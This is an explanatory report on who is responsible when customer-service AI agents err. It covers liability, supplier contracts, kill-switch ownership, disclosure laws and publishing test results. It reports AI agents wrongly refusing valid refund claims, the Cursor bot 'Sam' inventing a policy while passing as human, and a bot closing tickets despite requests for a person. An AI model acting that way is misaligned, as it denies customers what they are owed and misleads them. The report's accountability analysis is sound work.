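That remedy is incomplete because the agent can keep refusing valid claims until the new prompt is ready. If it wrongly refuses 20 customers a day and the prompt takes five days to write and test, another 100 customers will lose their refunds. In the meantime, the retailer should send all refusals to staff, then search the log for customers the agent has already wrongly refused and pay them. The guidance gives no error rate, sample size or deadline for a correction, so the retailer has to set its own.

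### What contracts can shift

At least three companies may have contributed to a wrong refusal. The model developer trained the model, the agent supplier built the software around it, and the retailer provided the policy and decided what the agent could do. The customer usually has a contract only with the retailer.

The companies can agree among themselves who bears the cost. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators". The retailer must therefore pay the customer and then try to recover the money from its supplier.

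The retailer may not recover much from its supplier. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report that standard contracts cap the supplier's damages at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays $5,000 a month and a faulty update causes $200,000 in losses, it could recover at most $60,000. The contract is more useful for securing terms that help before anything goes wrong, such as notice of a new model, access to the logs and the right to stop the agent immediately. If the supplier won't agree to these terms, the retailer has a reason not to promote the agent, however well it performs.

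Suppliers can also face direct claims. PYMNTS reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday on the theory that its screening software acted as an agent of the employers using it. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. According to DLA Piper, these companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault.

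### Whether liability makes companies careful

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call liability "the accountability we need" when discussing a German ruling that made Google responsible for its AI search summaries. Their argument, as Heaton (2026) explains it in *You can't blame the AI*, is that a company would be liable for errors by human writers, so it should not escape liability by using AI. Holding the company liable is also practical because it knows its own policies, can test the agent and can correct it for every customer at once. Aesthetify acted within days of a warning letter.

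But liability works only if people claim, and few would do what Moffatt did, pursuing an airline for 15 months over C$650.88. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers who are each owed $38, and 2% of them pursue the claim successfully. The retailer pays:

1,000 × $38 × 0.02 = $760

The retailer keeps the other $37,240. If better testing would have cost $5,000, the retailer saved money by skipping it, at least until it began to lose customers. To make the retailer bear the full loss, each successful claim would have to cost it $38/0.02, or $1,900. If the agent had instead paid 1,000 refunds that it should have refused, the retailer would have lost $38,000. Liability for small claims therefore leaves a company with a reason to prefer an agent that refuses too often.

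Consumer associations and regulators can partly close this gap because they don't need each customer to sue. No patient had to bring the Hamm case, and the UK authority can base its fine on turnover. Complaints can help them find problems. For example, the China Consumers Association reported that in the first half of 2026 many consumers complained about unreliable AI answers and difficulty reaching a person (CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026)).

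Stricter liability can also make agents less useful. Aesthetify's correction included a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist, even though the company had advertised some of its other doctors as holding specialist titles. The filter prevents the false claim, but it probably also blocks some true and useful answers. A retailer that fears every mistake might similarly have its agent answer all questions with a link to the returns policy.

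On balance, liability gives a company good reason to be careful, but it doesn't reliably show how careful the company should be. This is another reason for the retailer to count customers' losses in the cost of the agent's mistakes, even if it expects few claims.

### A named owner who can stop the agent

The law makes the company responsible, but within the company each department may assume that another is dealing with a problem. An Air Canada employee knew in February 2023 that the chatbot was misleading customers. The decision doesn't record who was supposed to correct it, or when anyone did. A company can correct errors promptly, as the UK guidance requires, only if somebody has the authority to act.

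Before each promotion, the retailer should therefore name one person as the agent's owner. Neither *Moffatt* nor the guidance requires this, but it is the simplest way to meet the duties they describe. The owner should receive the audit results, complaints and supplier notices, and should approve the promotion in writing. The owner must also be able to remove the refund tool or stop the agent without asking anyone else, including the manager whose budget benefits from the agent.

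The agent runs while the owner is asleep, so she needs a deputy on every shift. If staff discover at 6 p.m. on Friday that the agent is wrongly refusing 20 customers a day, and nobody can act until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will wrongly refuse about 50 more. The retailer can test the arrangement by having an employee report a made-up fault to the customer service desk one evening and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can remove the tool. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent easily, but only the owner should be able to restart it.

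Naming an owner could also give the company someone to blame. If the owner has no budget for audits or must persuade others before she can stop the agent, her title protects her superiors more than it protects customers. An owner whose bonus depends on the agent's savings would also lose money by stopping it, so the retailer should choose someone else or change the bonus.

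## Cursor's support bot and disclosure to customers

A customer is more likely to question an agent's mistake, and to report it to someone who can correct it, if she knows that an AI wrote the answer. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, received support emails signed "Sam", with no notice that an AI had written them.

### The login policy that Sam invented

Some of Cursor's customers were logged out when they switched computers. One emailed support to ask why. An AI system named Sam replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

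The customer described the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions, while others complained about the lack of transparency. She does not say how many cancelled, so the cost to Cursor is unknown.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines. He added that Cursor had changed its login session security and was investigating whether the change had caused problems (NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*). He also apologised, and wrote on Hacker News that the company had refunded the customer and now labelled AI replies to support emails.

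Sam's answer may have delayed the discovery of a software fault, because customers who believe a logout is intentional have no reason to report it. Sam did all this with an email, without issuing a refund or changing an account. The refund agent could do the same kind of damage as early as its Answer stage.

The AI label solved only part of the problem. In *How to get a human reply*, a thread on Cursor's forum, customers describe replies from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". One writes that the assistant answered and closed three tickets in about ten days, despite a direct request for a person. Customers in another thread, *Contact human support*, say the assistant transfers a case if the customer asks or pushes hard enough. People satisfied with support rarely post about it, so these threads don't show how often transfers fail.

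In a third thread, *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, some customers suspect that billing staff and forum moderators are bots too. The posts don't establish whether this is true. If the staff and moderators are human, they have also lost those customers' trust.

### Four things to disclose

Cursor's label tells customers one thing, that the reply came from an AI. A company can also disclose what the agent may do, how to reach a person, and how well the agent has performed. Singapore's list of what to tell users includes the first three but not performance. The retailer could cover all four like this:

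| | Answer | Limited action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It is an AI** | A notice at the start of each chat and at the top of each email | The same, with a reminder when the agent decides a refund | The same, with a reminder before each account change |
| **What it may do** | "I can check orders and explain our policy. Staff decide all refunds." | "I can refund up to $50. Staff decide larger claims." | A short list of the refunds, exchanges and account changes it can make, and of what only staff can do |
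| **How to reach a person** | A button in each chat and a staff address in each email | The same, and a way to contest a refusal | The same, and an urgent contact for changes the customer didn't request |
| **How well it has performed** | The share of audited answers that were wrong | The share of valid claims refused and of invalid claims paid | Separate results for refunds, exchanges and account changes |

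The second row has to change whenever the agent's permissions change. If the retailer demotes the agent from Limited action to Answer but forgets to update the notice, the agent will keep telling customers that it can refund $50. The retailer can avoid this by having its software generate the notice from the current permission settings.

The audit results in the last row do not belong in the chat. The retailer could put them on a page that the notice links to. A customer with a cracked kettle won't read them before asking for a refund, but journalists, consumer groups and other companies might.

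None of these notices would have made Sam's answer correct. A customer who knows an AI wrote it may check the policy page, but she may also assume that the company has given its agent the correct policy. Disclosure therefore can't replace the tests that an agent should pass before it answers customers.

### What the EU requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that that year's amendments to the Act, called the AI Omnibus, did not postpone this duty. The amendments did give some existing systems until December 2, 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

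Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own refund agent is therefore the provider. If the retailer uses a supplier's finished product without modifying it, the supplier is normally the provider. A retailer that retrains the product and presents it as its own takes on the duty.

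This differs from common practice before the disclosure duty took effect. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms for building agents generally left disclosure to the company deploying the agent. They found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents in their index.

The guidelines require the provider to tell each person clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant" or a general statement that the website uses AI. An email from an agent could carry a label at the top. One notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects riskier settings, including complaints handling, to need reminders. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

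The rule doesn't cover the refund agent's Draft stage, because employees check and send the replies. But under the guidelines, only replies that people have "properly reviewed" are exempt, and companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. Reflexive approval might not meet that standard, so the retailer has another reason to watch for it.

#### The exception for obvious cases

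A provider need not tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider has to show that it is obvious, taking into account everyone likely to use the system. The European Commission would limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt. A coding tool sold only to professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may mistake for a person's does not.

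Cursor's customers are mostly programmers, but some still thought Sam was a person. The retailer's customers include children, elderly people and others who may know little about AI, so it should not rely on the exception.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act itself allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a company with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000.

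### Narrower duties in three US states

No general federal rule in the United States matches Article 50(1), and the states differ on what triggers disclosure. California, Maine and Utah have three different triggers:

| State | When a business must disclose its bot | An agent that signs as "Sam" and refuses a refund |
|---|---|---|
| California | When it intends to mislead a person about the bot's identity in order to deceive them and encourage a transaction | Probably not covered |
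| Maine | When a reasonable consumer might believe the bot is a person | Must disclose |
| Utah | For most businesses, when a consumer clearly asks | Must disclose if the customer asks |

The conditions of California's disclosure law are the hardest to prove, because they include an intent to mislead for a particular purpose (DLA Piper, 2026). An agent that refuses a refund isn't encouraging anyone to buy. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes California's law and a similar one in New Jersey as bans on using undisclosed bots to knowingly deceive consumers in online commercial transactions.

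Maine's law took effect in September 2025, five months after the Cursor incident. It applies to trade and commerce with consumers, and a violation also breaches the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act (Maine Legislature, *Maine Revised Statutes*, 2025). A customer doesn't have to prove the company's intent. The law doesn't specify when or how often the notice must appear (*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*), so it is less demanding than the EU's rule.

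Utah's rule, as amended in 2025, protects customers who already suspect they are talking to a machine, but it does little for those who never think to ask, like anyone who assumed from the signature that Sam was a person.

None of the three laws requires every customer-service agent to identify itself as AI in every conversation. A retailer that operates in several states would find it simpler to always disclose this than to have its software decide which customers might be deceived.

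Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to form relationships with users, may also apply to some customer-service agents. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, exempts bots used only for customer service. But ZwillGen warns that Washington and Georgia still cover such bots if they sustain a relationship over several interactions or elicit emotional responses. These laws could therefore cover a refund agent that remembers a customer's bereavement and asks about it a month later.

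### What happened when a sales bot identified itself

Companies have a financial reason to disclose as little as the law allows. In the best-known experiment, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Some customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot.

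When the chatbot didn't tell customers it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to slightly below the inexperienced workers' level. If an inexperienced worker sold to 5 customers in 100, the undisclosed chatbot would sell to about 20 and the disclosed one to about 4.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and had much shorter calls. They rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the undisclosed version. The effect was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. European companies can't delay disclosure this way, because Article 50 requires it by the first interaction.

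The result may not carry over to refunds. The customers in the experiment hadn't asked for a call and lost little by hanging up, whereas someone who wants a refund for a cracked kettle has a reason to continue. Many more people have also used AI since 2019, which should make the effect smaller if prior experience with AI still reduces it.

Later research on customer service supports disclosure more. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) reports two experiments on whether customers would stay with a company. When the service was critical to the customer, disclosure reduced trust, which made customers less likely to stay. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to stay. One plausible reason is that people expect less of a machine and so blame the company less for its failure.

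### Whether hiding the agent pays

The usual reply to the sales figures is that customers who discover a hidden AI lose more trust than disclosure would have cost. The retailer can work out how often customers would have to find out for this to be true. Say that hiding the agent earns an extra $2 per conversation, and that a customer who discovers it takes away $100 of future profit. If d is the share of customers who find out, hiding the agent loses money when:

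100d > 2, or d > 2%

This threshold is too high if customers talk to one another. One customer's posts about Sam reached many people who had never written to Cursor's support. If each discovery also drives away nine other customers, the loss is $1,000 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. Customers are also most likely to discover that a support agent is an AI when it makes a strange mistake, which is when the company most needs their patience.

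The evidence for the reply is nevertheless weaker than the evidence for the incentive. The Cursor incident combined a hidden AI with a false policy and an unexplained fault, so it is unclear how much of the anger was about the hidden AI. Goldman reports that Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told her followers that "users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who finds that an AI-written email with a person's signature "feels like being lied to". These are opinions, and most concealed agents that never cause a scandal leave no public evidence.

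A company may therefore be right to expect a profit from hiding that its agent is an AI, at least for a while. That is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose, because if only honest companies disclose, they lose sales to competitors that don't. A rule that applies to all companies removes most of that disadvantage. Even if disclosure reduces profits, customers have an interest in knowing whether they are dealing with an AI, since they may want to withhold private details, check an answer or ask for a person sooner.

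The retailer can still look for the least disruptive way to disclose that the agent is an AI. It could show each customer one of two clear notices, chosen at random: one that says only "I'm an AI" and one that adds what the agent can do and how to reach staff. It would compare how many problems the agent solved, how many customers asked for a person, and how many could say afterwards that they had dealt with an AI. The retailer should reject a notice that reduces requests for staff only because customers overlook it.

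### How little developers publish about testing

The performance row in the disclosure table is the one that companies fill in least. The latest AI Agent Index, which runs to the end of 2025, also looked for public information on each agent's safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found these gaps:

- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer published no internal safety results.
- For 23, there was no information about testing by outsiders.
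- Only four had a system card about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

By comparison, nine agents had published capability test scores. Of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy, only the four with their own system cards had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page.

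Business platforms, the kind of product a retailer might buy, had the largest gaps. Information was missing from 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Their developers tended to publish data security certificates, which reveal little about whether an agent refuses valid claims.

The index covers only public information, so it omits any test results that a supplier shows to a business customer under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, including specialised customer-service products. Developers may have published more information during 2026.

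A retailer can respond to these gaps by asking for the supplier's test results before signing a contract. If the supplier has tested its agent but won't share the results even in confidence, the retailer should assume nothing about the agent's reliability.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

The main objection to publishing performance figures is that dishonest customers will read them too. If the retailer reported that forged courier letters fooled its agent in 9% of tests and forged photos in 1%, a fraudster would know which to try first. A company might also avoid looking for weaknesses if it had to publish everything it found.

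But fraudsters can learn much of this by sending the agent a hundred messages. An honest customer with one cracked kettle has no such way to estimate how often the agent wrongly refuses people, so keeping ordinary error rates secret mostly leaves honest customers uninformed. Publishing an overall rate also helps attackers little, because it doesn't reveal which words or documents work. Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser agent at several stages without giving readers a working attack.

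The retailer could publish its overall audit results and keep the attack methods private. In a useful entry, it might report that employees checked 1,000 randomly chosen refund decisions in September and found 30 wrong, including 22 refusals of valid claims. It should also name the agent's version and give the uncertainty range for the error rate, here about 2% to 4%.

The retailer should keep private the texts of successful attacks, the signs that trigger a fraud check, and any weakness it hasn't yet repaired, though it can show these to its auditor and its supplier. It also needs a private way for outsiders to report weaknesses; 18 of the 30 agents in the index had one. Once the retailer has repaired a weakness, it can usually describe the problem in general terms without much risk.

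The $50 cap is a harder case because customers need to know it, but a fraudster who learns that staff decide larger claims may send several claims for $49. Hiding the cap would not help for long, since anyone could find it by making a few claims of different sizes. The retailer would do better to announce the cap and have its software total each customer's refunds over 30 days, so that several small claims go to an employee as one large claim would.
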